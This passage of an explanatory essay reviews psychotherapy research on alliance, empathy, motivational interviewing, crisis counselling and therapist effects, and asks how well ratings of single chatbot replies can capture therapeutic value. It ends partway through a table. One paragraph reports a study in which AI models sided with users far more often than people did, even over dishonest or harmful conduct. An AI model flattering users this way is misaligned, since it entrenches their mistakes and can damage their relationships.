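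Wampold thinks techniques help by giving people hope and prompting healthy action, not by repairing a particular fault. On his view, exposure could help the man who avoids trains, but another treatment that the man found convincing should help about as much.

### Comparisons between therapies

If Wampold is right, trials that randomly assign patients to one therapy or another should find little difference between them. Cuijpers and colleagues collected meta-analyses of such trials. In this selection, a positive number means the first therapy did better.

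| Problem | Comparison | Difference in standard deviations (confidence interval) | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | CBT against all others | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) | 41 |
| Depression | CBT against supportive therapy | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 16 |
| Depression | Non-directive supportive therapy against all others | −0.20 (−0.32 to −0.08) | 30 |
| Anxiety disorders | CBT against all others | 0.14 (−0.08 to 0.35) | 13 |
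| Eating disorders | CBT against all others | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.46) | 11 |
| Post-traumatic stress | CBT focused on the trauma against all others | 0.48 (0.14 to 0.83) | 10 |
| Post-traumatic stress | CBT against EMDR | −0.43 (−0.86 to −0.01) | 11 |
| Psychosis | Befriending against all others | −0.37 (−0.60 to −0.13) | 11 |

The Dodo's verdict holds fairly well for depression but poorly for post-traumatic stress. Befriending, which offers friendly conversation with little technique, did worse than other treatments for psychosis. This seems to count against the view that warmth is enough, which Wampold doesn't hold. He would expect befriending to do worse because it gives patients no explanation of their illness and no plan.

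Supporters of common factors have two general replies to results like these. The first is that researchers sometimes compare their favourite therapy with a weak imitation of another, so the only fair comparisons are between "bona fide" therapies, which have a serious psychological basis and which trained therapists deliver. In one set of depression trials, CBT's advantage disappeared once the comparison was restricted to bona fide therapies. The second is that researchers tend to get results that favour the therapy they believe in. A review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance and their results. The first reply can't explain the gap between CBT and EMDR, in which patients recall a trauma while making guided eye movements, because both are bona fide therapies.

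*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* tested both replies on 50 studies of humanistic therapies, which put the empathic relationship at the centre of treatment. At the end of treatment, neither researcher allegiance nor bona fide status clearly explained why humanistic therapies reduced symptoms less than the therapies they were compared with. But allegiance seemed to matter at follow-up, when humanistic therapies did worse by about 0.37 standard deviations where the researchers were biased against them and 0.16 where the researchers had no clear bias.

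The same studies offer some support for specific techniques in anxiety. Humanistic therapies trailed by about 0.56 standard deviations at the end of treatment for anxiety disorders, compared with 0.16 for other problems. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, they ran many others, and the extra gap was not evident at follow-up. Cuijpers and colleagues describe another mixed result for social anxiety. CBT beat psychodynamic therapy, which explores inner conflicts and past relationships, by 0.56 standard deviations, but exposure combined with social skills training was not clearly better than psychodynamic therapy.

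Most individual trials are too small to show whether one therapy works better than another. Cuijpers and colleagues estimate that depressed patients would notice a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, and that a trial needs 548 people to detect it reliably. In 46 trials comparing CBT with another therapy for depression, the average size was 52 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.79 standard deviations. When a trial of that size finds no significant difference, one therapy could still be better by enough for patients to notice.

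Even if therapies were equally effective, they could work in different ways. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others, and improvement in one of these can spread to the rest. CBT might start by changing beliefs, and another therapy by improving relationships. Attempts to observe such differences have been inconclusive. A meta-analysis of 26 studies found that CBT made depressed people's thinking less distorted, but that other therapies and antidepressants generally did so about as much. Changing distorted thoughts may be how people recover under any treatment, or the distortion may just be a symptom that fades along with the others.

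### Removing and adding parts of a therapy

Component studies test techniques more directly. Researchers randomly assign patients to a therapy or to the same therapy with one part removed or added.

Ahn and Wampold pooled 27 component studies in 2001 and found no evidence that the parts mattered. Bell and colleagues pooled 66 in 2013 and found that removing a part made no clear difference, but adding one brought a small benefit that was larger at follow-up. Wampold and others reanalyzed the data and could not reproduce the benefit at follow-up. Most recently, in 16 studies of depression, full treatments did 0.21 standard deviations better (about one point on the PHQ-9) than treatments with a part removed.

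Cuijpers and colleagues think these studies are too weak to support either side. Only one of the 16 had a low risk of bias. All but one had at most 19% of the patients they needed to detect a real effect. The exception added training in managing emotions to CBT and found a benefit. Three small studies also found that work on patients' beliefs helped more when therapists added behavioural activation.

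Averaging the effects of different components is also a doubtful way to find out whether any one of them matters. Exposure could be essential for treating panic even if most of what therapists do in a session is dispensable, and an average would then describe neither exposure nor the other components accurately.

Clinicians often cite precise figures for how much each kind of factor contributes. In a 1992 pie chart, Michael Lambert attributed 30% of patients' improvement to common factors, 15% to specific techniques, and the rest to placebo effects and events outside therapy. He based these figures on his impressions of the literature. A later meta-analysis of depression trials, led by Cuijpers, estimated about 50% for common factors and 17% for specific ones, but Cuijpers warns against relying on its figures too, because most of the trials had a considerable risk of bias.

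### What alliance and empathy predict

The best-known evidence for common factors concerns the alliance, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent samples with more than 30,000 patients. The alliance correlated with outcome at 0.278 (confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299), which accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. A patient with an above-average alliance has about a 59% chance of an above-average outcome.

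*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) found almost the same correlation for empathy, 0.28, in 82 samples with 6,138 patients. Both correlations are well above the overall 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence that Webb and colleagues found.

We can't conclude that relationships matter more than techniques. Therapists adjust their use of a technique to each patient's needs, which can hide its effect. Much of the correlation between alliance and outcome may also arise without the alliance causing improvement. A patient whose depression lifts in the second week will probably think better of their therapist, and someone who trusts people easily may get on with the therapist and also have friends who help them recover.

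Cuijpers and colleagues mainly object that research has not shown that the therapeutic alliance causes improvement. They argue that researchers would have to establish that the alliance improves before symptoms do, that a bigger change in it brings a bigger change in symptoms, and that nothing else drives both. Researchers would also need experiments and a plausible theory of how the alliance works. In their judgment, no common or specific factor has met this standard.

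Flückiger and colleagues can answer some of the simpler doubts about the correlation between alliance and outcome. If patients who feel better rate everything more favourably, the correlation should shrink when someone else measures the outcome. It shrank only slightly, from 0.25 when patients reported their own outcomes to 0.22 when independent observers assessed them and 0.23 for measures such as days sober or a return to hospital. Correlations adjusted for differences such as how ill patients were at the start were no smaller than unadjusted ones. The correlation was weaker for alliance in the first five sessions (0.22) than near the end (0.30), when patients already know whether therapy has helped.

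### Following the same patient from week to week

A stronger reply to Cuijpers and colleagues comes from studies that measure both alliance and symptoms at every session. Suppose Dana usually rates her alliance 4 out of 5 and Erik usually rates his 3. Comparing the two of them mixes up the alliance with everything else that differs between them, including how readily they trust people. Researchers can instead compare Dana with herself, checking whether a 4.5 after one session is followed by lower symptoms than expected before the next. Her trusting nature can't explain that result, because it was the same in both weeks.

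*The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) pooled individual patients' data from studies of this kind. According to *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, higher alliance and lower symptoms went together within the same patient over the first seven sessions, and each influenced the other. Feeling better does improve the alliance, as the sceptics say, but this probably doesn't fully explain the link between alliance and symptoms.

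Cuijpers and colleagues call such work a step in the right direction, but not proof. Comparing Dana with herself removes only influences that stay constant. If her brother moves back to town between two sessions, she may feel more hopeful about everything, including her therapist, and her depression may lift a week later because she has company. Researchers could rule this out with an experiment in which some therapists strengthen the alliance and others keep it steady. Cuijpers and colleagues consider such an experiment ethically difficult but not impossible.

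The size of the effect may also depend on the problem. The alliance correlated with outcome at only 0.15 in eating disorders, where CBT has a clear advantage over other therapies, so technique might matter more there. But post-traumatic stress doesn't fit this pattern, since it has both a strong link with alliance (0.31) and large differences between therapies. Many researchers now think the two kinds of factor work together. For example, someone terrified of trains is unlikely to board one on the advice of a therapist they don't trust. McAleavey and Castonguay (2015) argue that both kinds of factor are probably present in any therapy and that it is more useful to study how they interact.

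### What each view implies for ratings

If specific techniques account for most of therapy's benefit, ratings of single replies could capture much of what makes a chatbot effective. A clinician can see that the second reply to the man in the train example describes exposure correctly and that the first may help him avoid the problem. An expert reply would also be a reasonable standard, since a chatbot that matched it would be recommending the right procedure, though the man would still have to board the train for the procedure to help him.

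Expert replies are a poorer standard for scoring a chatbot when several therapies work equally well, as they may for depression. One expert might write about testing beliefs and another about a strained marriage. If both replies would help, a chatbot that writes about the marriage will wrongly lose points when compared with the first expert's reply. This is true whether the therapies work through the same mechanism or different ones.

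If the relationship accounts for most of a treatment's effect, much of what matters lies outside the reply. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes Wampold and his colleague Zac Imel as saying that, for a treatment to be effective, the client has to accept its rationale and believe that the therapist understands them. A rater can judge whether an explanation of panic is sensible, but not whether this man believes it. A rater who sees only the first reply also can't know whether he will come back after a bad journey, or whether the chatbot will remember that he was going to attempt one.

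Flückiger and colleagues similarly describe the alliance between human therapists and their clients as something that develops through every interaction, and say that nobody can label a particular response as "the alliance". In an example from CBT for anxiety, a client laughingly calls his thought diary "damned silly stuff". The therapist asks whether the silly part was his thoughts and emotions or the diary itself. A rater who saw only that question might mark it as cold. In the session, the client answers that it was a bit of both and admits that he fears what an honest look at himself might lead to. The therapist then asks whether his wife reads the diary, and learns that he isn't sure whether to discuss it with her.

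A single reply may still show something of the relationship. Flückiger and colleagues contrast the alliance with an empathic response, which an observer can identify as a particular statement. A reader can often tell whether a reply shows understanding of a message. Contempt is also easy to see, and a contemptuous first reply may prevent a relationship from forming. If common factors matter most, rating empathy could be more useful than rating technique, even though empathy is only part of what helps.

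But visible signs of empathy can be a poor guide to empathy itself. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples to test whether therapists did better when they reflected back what clients had told them. Whether therapists made such remarks had virtually no relation to effectiveness within the session, just after it or at the end of treatment. Elliott and colleagues conclude that timing, delivery and adjustment to the client are critical. This result doesn't show that such remarks are useless, because responsiveness could also produce it, but it is a further reason not to give a chatbot a point for each one.

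### Patients, therapists and observers as raters

Observers' ratings of the alliance predict outcome almost as well as patients' ratings do. In the analysis by Flückiger and colleagues, the correlation with outcome was 0.25 when patients rated the alliance and 0.22 when either therapists or observers did. The lower figure for observers could be due to chance. If only the patient's own experience mattered, the difference should be much larger.

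The 2018 meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues found that ratings of a therapist's empathy by patients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than tests of empathic accuracy, which measure whether a therapist correctly guesses what the patient is thinking or feeling. An earlier version, *Empathy* (2011), reported that patients' and observers' ratings predicted outcome better than therapists' ratings of themselves.

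The weak results for accuracy matter for chatbots because a developer can easily test whether a model names the right emotion in a message. A good score on such a test shows that the model can identify the emotion, but not that the user will feel understood. A model might correctly infer that the man on the train is ashamed, then tell him this so bluntly that he closes the app.

The results for observers are more encouraging for people who rate chatbots, because they show that an outsider who never felt the patient's distress can still judge a relationship well enough to predict something about recovery. But observers of therapy also hear how the patient responds and how the therapist takes any correction. A clinician who rates a chatbot's first reply hears neither, so the figure of 0.22 doesn't apply to that clinician's ratings.

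"Alliance" can also mean different things to different raters. The studies that Flückiger and colleagues pooled used 39 different measures, and the four best-known ones share less than half of their variation. The same chatbot behaviour could therefore score well on one questionnaire and poorly on another.

### Readers who found chatbots more empathic

The most widely reported studies of chatbot empathy asked outside readers to judge single replies. Quartz describes two of them in an article on AI and therapy. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with 195 answers that physicians had written on a Reddit forum for medical questions. Health professionals rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred the chatbot's answers 78.6% of the time.

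The second study, published in *PLOS Mental Health* in 2025, was about couple therapy. Thirteen licensed therapists and ChatGPT, using GPT-4, responded to written scenarios. The 830 participants could not reliably tell which replies came from ChatGPT, but they rated its replies higher for warmth and connection.

Both studies measured how empathic a piece of writing seemed to someone who hadn't asked for help. This is worth measuring, since what outside observers notice in therapy can predict its outcome. But neither study recorded whether the person with the problem felt understood. Neither followed anyone's health afterwards, and the couple therapy study had no patients to follow.

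The comparisons also give the chatbots an advantage. Physicians who volunteer on Reddit aren't responsible for the continuing care of the people they answer, and their median answer was 52 words long, compared with 211 for ChatGPT. Quartz attributes the chatbot's advantage to this difference. Length may well explain part of it, because a doctor who writes 52 words has little room for sympathy after answering the question. But the medians don't show how much of the gap would remain if the answers were equally long. The 4.6% figure is better evidence about brief forum posts than about how physicians treat patients they know.

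Real users usually know they are talking to a machine, unlike readers who can't tell which reply came from one. Knowing this may make a sympathetic sentence mean less to users because nobody felt the sympathy, or more if they are too ashamed to confide in another person.

Readers may also mistake agreement for empathy. Quartz reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 leading models and found that the models backed the user 49% more often than people did, even when the user described something dishonest or harmful. After one agreeable answer, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to admit their part in a conflict. Someone who has just argued with their partner may find such an answer very understanding, and so may a stranger who rates it, but the relationship may still get worse if the user then refuses to apologise.

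### Alliance with a chatbot

A user can have an alliance with a chatbot in the questionnaire's sense whether or not the chatbot has feelings, because the questions are about the user's experience, such as whether they feel respected and agree with the other party on what to work on. In the 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, users rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists. Their symptoms also fell more than those of people on a waiting list.

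These two results don't show that the alliance produced the improvement. Users may have liked Therabot because they were getting better, or they may have improved because it taught them useful techniques. A high average rating also doesn't show that alliance ratings correlate with improvement. If every user rated the alliance 4 out of 5, the ratings couldn't predict who improved.

The closest large body of evidence comes from internet therapy. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome in 23 samples, almost exactly the same as for in-person therapy, so the link doesn't depend on the patient and therapist being in the same room. But these treatments usually involve a human therapist, if only by message, and patients may value knowing that someone will read what they write.

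An overall alliance score could be misleading for chatbots if it mostly reflects the bond. A user who talks to a chatbot every night and finds it kind, but never decides on anything to change, might rate the bond 5 out of 5 and agreement on tasks 2. The average of 3.5 would look respectable, although conversations like these are unlikely to get the man in the earlier example back on a train. If researchers reported the parts separately, they could see which of them correlates with later improvement.

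For the claim that one model is better than another, the average alliance across a model's users may be more informative than any one user's score. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who build better alliances on average also have somewhat better results. If the same is true of chatbots, a developer could compare models by asking a few thousand users of each about their alliance after two weeks. The developer would have to include people who had stopped using the chatbot, because those who dislike it are likely to leave early, and surveying only the remaining users would make it look better than it is.

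To run the kind of experiment Cuijpers and colleagues want, a developer could let a chatbot remember earlier conversations with a random half of its users, then measure alliance and symptoms every week. If memory first strengthened the alliance and then reduced symptoms, that would be better evidence that the alliance helps than any correlation from therapy. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because a chatbot that remembers which trips a user has already tried can also give better advice about the next one.

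## Single utterances in therapy and crisis counselling

A competence or alliance score covers the hundreds of remarks a therapist makes in a session, whereas someone rating a chatbot's reply judges only one. The most comparable research on human counsellors therefore looks at single utterances. Much of it concerns motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing a behaviour, such as how much they drink.

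The theory behind motivational interviewing is unusually easy to test one step at a time. In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009), Miller and Rose proposed that a skilled counsellor draws out change talk, which is anything a client says in favour of changing, and that change talk leads to change. The opposite, sustain talk, is the client's arguments for carrying on as before. In this theory, the therapist's remark affects the client's next remark, which affects what the client does weeks or months later. Miller and Rose also thought that empathy mattered in its own right.

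### Coding a conversation line by line

To test the chain, researchers label everything that both people say. Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, used recordings of 92 college students who had to attend a session about their drinking after an incident. Four research assistants, each with about 40 hours of training, split the transcripts into utterances, each of which is one complete thought. They gave every therapist utterance one of 17 labels and marked every client utterance as change talk, sustain talk or neutral. Under their rules, an invented conversation with a man who drinks heavily might look like this:

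| Utterance | Label |
|---|---|
| "What bothers you about your drinking?" | Therapist: open question |
| "I missed two shifts last month because of it." | Client: change talk |
| "You're scared of losing this job." | Therapist: complex reflection |
| "I can't afford to lose it." | Client: change talk |
| "But drink is the only thing that gets me to sleep." | Client: sustain talk |
| "It took guts to tell me that." | Therapist: affirmation |
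| "I could probably leave it alone on work nights." | Client: change talk |
| "You've got to stop completely." | Therapist: direction |
| "It isn't that bad." | Client: sustain talk |
| "How many did you have last night?" | Therapist: closed question |
| "Four." | Client: neutral |

The man's answer about his job counts as two utterances because one half favours change and the other opposes it. The therapist's open question, reflection and affirmation are "MI-consistent", meaning that motivational interviewing prescribes them. The order to stop is "MI-inconsistent", and the closed question is neither. Three of the man's five utterances for or against change are change talk, so his proportion of change talk is 60%.

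Some coders also score how strong each statement is. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* describes a scale from −5 to +5, with six categories of statement, including desire ("I want to cut back on using marijuana") and commitment ("I swear I will never use marijuana").

Even trained coders disagree on some labels. In the student sessions, their totals per session agreed very well for open questions (intraclass correlation 0.92) and change talk (0.85), but less well for reflections (about 0.60) and sustain talk (0.54). Agreement was only 0.29 for "support", which covers remarks like "That must have been difficult", so Apodaca and colleagues left it out of the analysis. A rater might look for such remarks when scoring a chatbot's empathy. "I ended up blacking out on Friday night" is also listed among the published examples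 of sustain talk, although it sounds like a reason to drink less and may be a misprint.

### What clients say next

Apodaca and colleagues then checked whether the client utterances that directly followed a therapist's were change talk or sustain talk more often than expected by chance.

| Therapist's utterance | Change talk next | Sustain talk next |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | More | Less |
| Open question | More | More |
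| Simple or complex reflection | More | More |
| Closed question | Less | Less |
| Giving information | Less | Less |
| "Mm hmm" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Affirmations were the only type of utterance followed by both more change talk and less sustain talk than usual. Change talk followed them 40% of the time, compared with about 31% for therapists' utterances in general, and sustain talk followed 5% of the time, compared with about 13%. These percentages are based on small numbers, since clients directly answered only about 140 affirmations. Sustain talk followed in 8 cases, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

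These labels don't record what the therapist is asking about or reflecting, which matters a great deal. In a study of smokers with heart disease, *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation*, change talk followed 76% of coaches' reflections about quitting, and sustain talk followed 58% of their reflections about wanting to keep smoking. Some of this may be mostly politeness, since a client who hears "You'd like to quit for your daughter" can produce change talk by agreeing.

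The same kind of remark also has different effects on different people. After an affirmation, the students gave a neutral answer 55% of the time. In *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, which studied people with schizophrenia, about nine in ten answers to affirmations and similar remarks were neutral. In *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, change talk followed MI-consistent remarks, excluding questions and reflections about substance use, about as often as expected by chance (44 times, compared with an expected 43).

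### From the next remark to later behaviour

Two meta-analyses have tested the whole chain from therapists' remarks to clients' change talk to outcomes. The earlier one, *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014), pooled 12 studies with 1,004 people, mostly adults with alcohol problems. The correlation between MI-consistent remarks and change talk varied with the method of measurement, from 0.52 in studies that compared session totals to 0.09 in studies that looked at what came directly after each remark.

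Session length probably explains part of that gap. A therapist will make about three times as many reflections in an hour as in 20 minutes, and the client will produce about three times as much talk of every kind. The two totals will rise together even if reflections have no effect.

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 people in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, and obtained raw data for all but two of the studies. They calculated the correlations twice, once from counts and once from proportions, because proportions largely remove the effect of session length. The later behaviour was usually drinking or drug use, so a negative number in the last three rows means a better outcome.

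| Link | Counts | Proportions |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent remarks and change talk | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| MI-consistent remarks and sustain talk | 0.40 | – |
| Change talk and later problem behaviour | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Sustain talk and later problem behaviour | 0.19 | – |
| Therapist's empathy (rated for the session) and later problem behaviour | −0.04 | – |

Therapists can get clients to talk about changing, but how often clients do so is unrelated to how they behave later (the confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.06). Sustain talk predicts worse behaviour, and the recommended skills are associated with more of it. Only the balance between the two kinds of talk is related in the hoped-for direction to both the therapist's remarks and the client's later behaviour, and both correlations are weak. If the balance of talk were the only route from a therapist's remarks to a client's behaviour,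 the correlation between them would be 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.02.

The 2018 analysis includes data on how much Apodaca's students later drank. Affirmations drew more change talk from them, but the correlation between change talk and later drinking was −0.01, compared with 0.28 for sustain talk. The trial that supplied the recordings also found no strong evidence that the sessions worked better than a less intensive alternative. A supervisor who judged the therapists by how clients responded during sessions could have approved of remarks that had no effect on drinking.

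An unfavourable answer therefore seems more informative than a favourable one. But sustain talk may depend more on the client than on the therapist. Someone who depends heavily on alcohol has more reasons to defend drinking and is more likely to be drinking six months later, whatever the therapist says. Magill and colleagues don't think therapists should avoid sustain talk, since an undecided client has to be able to voice both sides.

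Studies also differ on which client statements about changing predict outcome. Amrhein and colleagues (2003) found that commitment late in a session predicted who would be doing well a year after drug treatment. In *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, Magill, Bernstein and colleagues (2019) pooled 13 studies of addiction and found that clients' reasons for and against changing predicted outcome, but statements of commitment did not. A chatbot that ended every conversation by getting the user to promise something might look effective in a transcript, but these results give little reason to expect the promise to last.

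The weak correlations do not show that a therapist's words are unimportant, because the therapists in these trials were trained and supervised. Their average empathy score was 4.3 out of 5, which left little room for differences in empathy to predict outcomes. Of the 29,673 utterances in the student sessions, 69 were MI-inconsistent. Most of those were advice given without asking permission, and none were confrontations. Magill and colleagues describe MI-inconsistent remarks as harmful because they are associated with more sustain talk (0.16), which is associated with worse behaviour (0.19). Multiplying the two gives about 0.03, which is weak evidence of harm. That estimate also comes from mild lapses by careful therapists, so it has little bearing on the effect of a cruel or reckless reply.

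### Labelling therapy by machine

Human coders are slow, so most of these studies have fewer than 100 clients. Michael Ewbank and colleagues trained a deep learning model to do the labelling, and used it on transcripts covering nearly 90,000 hours of CBT with almost 15,000 patients. The patients exchanged typed messages with a therapist in real time, so the transcripts look more like chatbot conversations than most therapy does. The study appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* online in 2019 and in print in 2020, and the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes* summarises it.

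The team defined 24 categories of things therapists do in a session, including setting an agenda, reviewing homework and setting goals. Another category, "change methods", covered CBT techniques such as teaching coping skills or looking for other explanations of an upsetting event. A psychologist labelled the therapists' words in nearly 300 sessions. The model was trained on these labels and then labelled the remaining sessions.

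Patients were more likely to improve when their therapists spent more of the treatment on change methods. Reviewing homework, setting goals in the first session and regularly setting an agenda were also associated with improvement. Patients whose sessions contained more talk unrelated to therapy were less likely to improve or stay engaged. The review *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* describes a second study, in which Ewbank's team labelled what patients said. Those who expressed a desire or commitment to change had higher odds of improving. This fits the theory of motivational interviewing better than Magill's results do, although the patients and the treatment were different.

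None of this shows that change methods caused the improvement, because they weren't randomly assigned. Here too, patients affect what their therapists do. A patient who keeps missing appointments spends the next session apologizing and rescheduling, which counts as talk unrelated to therapy, and may fail to improve because of whatever is making them miss appointments. With 15,000 patients, chance is an unlikely explanation for the links, but differences between patients can bias the results as much as they would with 150. Therapists' responsiveness could distort the results too.

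Ewbank's categories also measure only the total amount of each activity a patient received, so they can't show whether a particular explanation helped when the therapist gave it.

The Association's summary gives the direction of these links but not their size, which can be small. *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning*, another machine-learning study, related what therapists did and what they and their clients discussed to three outcomes. The combined correlation was 0.46 with clients' satisfaction and 0.43 with their engagement, but only 0.13 with the change in their scores on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. The content of the conversations therefore accounted for about 21% of the variation in satisfaction and less than 2% of the variation in improvement.

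Measurement noise may explain part of this contrast, since a change between two questionnaire scores is noisier than a single score. Still, expert ratings of a chatbot will probably predict users' satisfaction better than they predict symptoms.

In *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked whether any benefit from open questions and reflections comes from the techniques themselves or from the kind of therapist who uses them, which the other studies had left open. A computer rated 845,953 statements by 48 therapists who saw 610 clients at a university counselling centre. Therapists who, on average, used more open questions and reflections had clients who improved more. But among clients of the same therapist, those who received more of these techniques did not improve more.

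If open questions helped the clients who received them, both comparisons should have shown a link. The pattern fits better with the idea that good therapists ask more open questions and also help clients in ways the computer did not rate. Responsiveness could also explain the pattern. For chatbots, comparing therapists is similar to testing the better-model claim, and comparing one therapist's clients is similar to testing the better-response claim. On this evidence, a model's habits across many conversations may predict its users' outcomes even when the score for a single reply does not predict the outcome for the user who received it.

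Computer-rated empathy did not predict improvement in either comparison. Therapists scored lower on empathy with clients who had worse symptoms at the start. Either it is harder to be empathic with someone very unwell, or the computer's measure of empathy is better suited to easier conversations.

### Crisis counselling by text

Crisis lines are closer to how many people use chatbots, because the counsellor and the person seeking help are usually strangers and may have only one conversation. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016), Tim Althoff and colleagues studied what counsellors do in successful text conversations. In *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), Nguyen, Olson and colleagues studied the moments when such conversations go wrong and what volunteers learn from those moments.

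The study used more than 1.5 million conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free service that assigns people to counsellors at random. Counsellors therefore get easier or harder cases only by chance, unlike in most research on therapy. An LLM judge scored how well each conversation ended, from 1 to 5. A conversation scored low if the person left abruptly, and high if they seemed calmer and felt supported. The judge agreed with human readers 94% of the time, though privacy rules kept the number of human judgments small.

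A second model read each conversation message by message and forecast the chance that the person would leave abruptly. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much a counsellor's reply worsened the outlook as

worsening = chance of leaving after the person's answer − chance of leaving before the reply

If the forecast chance of a bad ending was 20% before the counsellor replied and 55% after the person answered, the outlook worsened by 35 percentage points. In each conversation that ended badly, the "downturn" is the counsellor's reply after which the outlook worsened most.

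Counsellors' replies at downturns were somewhat more informative than the rest of the conversation. Nguyen and colleagues paired counsellors whose early conversations had ended equally well, one from the quarter who later improved most and one from the quarter who improved least. A model given a sample of all their early messages correctly identified which counsellor had improved more 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given only the replies at downturns, it was right 60% of the time. The full method, which also used how counsellors handled similar moments afterwards, reached 62%. The team calls the gains modest. The test covered about 300 counsellors, so the difference between 57% and 60% is about ten people.

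A downturn does not prove that the counsellor said something wrong. The forecast may jump because the person reveals that they have taken pills, and they might have revealed this whatever the counsellor had written.

The larger limitation is that the study measured how the conversation ended, not how the person was afterwards. Someone who ends a conversation calmly may be in danger again within days, and someone who stops replying may only have a flat battery. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using follow-up surveys as another measure, if enough people answer them. The ending is still a better measure for a crisis line than it would be for the treatment of depression, because a crisis line exists to get people through the immediate crisis. Calming a frightened user is worthwhile even if the user's PHQ-9 score is the same a month later, but a developer who has measured only whether users became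 calmer can't claim that their depression improved.

### Why the same sentence can help or fail

A paraphrased conversation in *Adapting from Downturns* shows how hard it is to judge a remark by its type. A person wrote that they had wanted to die for a week and didn't know what to do. The counsellor answered, "You're brave for being so open with me", and asked for their first name. The method marked this reply as the downturn, and the person later left abruptly.

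A coder of motivational interviewing would probably label the compliment an affirmation, the only kind of remark that moved Apodaca's students in the right direction on both measures. An affirmation can acknowledge how difficult it is for a student to admit that he is losing friends because of his drinking, and invite him to go on. But the person in crisis had in effect asked what to do, and the counsellor responded with praise and asked for their name. Later in their career, the same counsellor answered a similar message by offering support and asking what had happened recently. One example can't show that the compliment drove the person away, but a rater scoring warmth might have given it a good score.

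Timing within a conversation matters as well. Magill and colleagues suggest that a counsellor should let a client explore both sides until the reasons for changing outweigh the reasons against, before moving on to a plan. The question "What do you like about drinking?" could help in the fifth minute but be a setback in the fortieth, when the client has just decided to stop. The client's readiness to change may matter too. The 2014 meta-analysis cites a study in which clients who were not ready to change drank more afterwards if their therapists had focused on their mixed feelings. Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Under what conditions?*, likewise concluded from 174 sessions with young Swiss men that the role of change talk depends on both the therapist and the client. However, the 2018 meta-analysis found that the balance of talk predicted later behaviour about equally well whether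 or not people had sought treatment.

Showing raters the user's next message would help them spot replies that went wrong. It would help less with identifying replies that have a lasting benefit, because the answers counsellors hope to hear from clients predict little about later outcomes.

A randomised trial like the one suggested earlier for reassurance could measure the lasting effect of one kind of reply, such as an open question. But it would need about 20,000 users to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.02, which is roughly what Magill's results imply for a whole session's remarks. Changing a single reply probably has a smaller effect, unless that reply does serious damage.

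## Differences between therapists, and tests of their single replies

The university study of open questions and reflections suggests that ratings may be better at picking out good therapists than good remarks. How useful that is depends on how much therapists differ in their results.

### Separating therapists from patients

The therapist effect is the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that is due to differences between therapists. If it is 5%, the other 95% is due to everything else, including the patients' illnesses, their lives outside therapy, and errors in the questionnaire.

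Researchers can't get this figure by comparing therapists' average results, because averages differ by chance. If twenty equally good therapists each treat ten patients, one of them will happen to get several who were about to recover anyway. A multilevel model allows for this by splitting each patient's improvement into three parts:

improvement = overall average + therapist's difference from that average + patient's difference from other patients of the same therapist

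The model estimates how widely the second and third parts vary, using the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Then

therapist effect = variance between therapists / (variance between therapists + variance between patients of the same therapist)

*The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* covered patients who had counselling or CBT in a British public service. The variance in outcomes was 2.1 between therapists and 34.6 between patients, so the therapist effect, meaning the share of variance between therapists, was 5.8%. The standard deviation between therapists was about 1.5 points (the square root of 2.1). Patients improved by 7.8 points on average, and by about 9.3 if their therapist was one standard deviation better than average. Of the 61 therapists, eight were clearly above average, ten were clearly below, and the other 43 were not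 distinguishable from the average.

The formula for averaging several raters also works for averaging several patients. With a therapist effect of 5%, the average result of ten patients has a reliability of only 0.34 as a measure of their therapist, so a clinic that dismissed its worst performer after ten patients would be acting mostly on chance. The average of 50 patients has a reliability of 0.72.

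### How much therapists differ

Ricks (1974) compared two therapists who treated disturbed adolescents. Four of the 15 patients of one therapist, whom the adolescents called "supershrink", later developed schizophrenia, compared with 11 of the other's 13. Two therapists are too few to establish much, but later reviews have pooled data on far more. *A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) updated an influential review by Baldwin and Imel and summarised an older one by Crits-Christoph and colleagues.

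| Review | What it pooled | Average therapist effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
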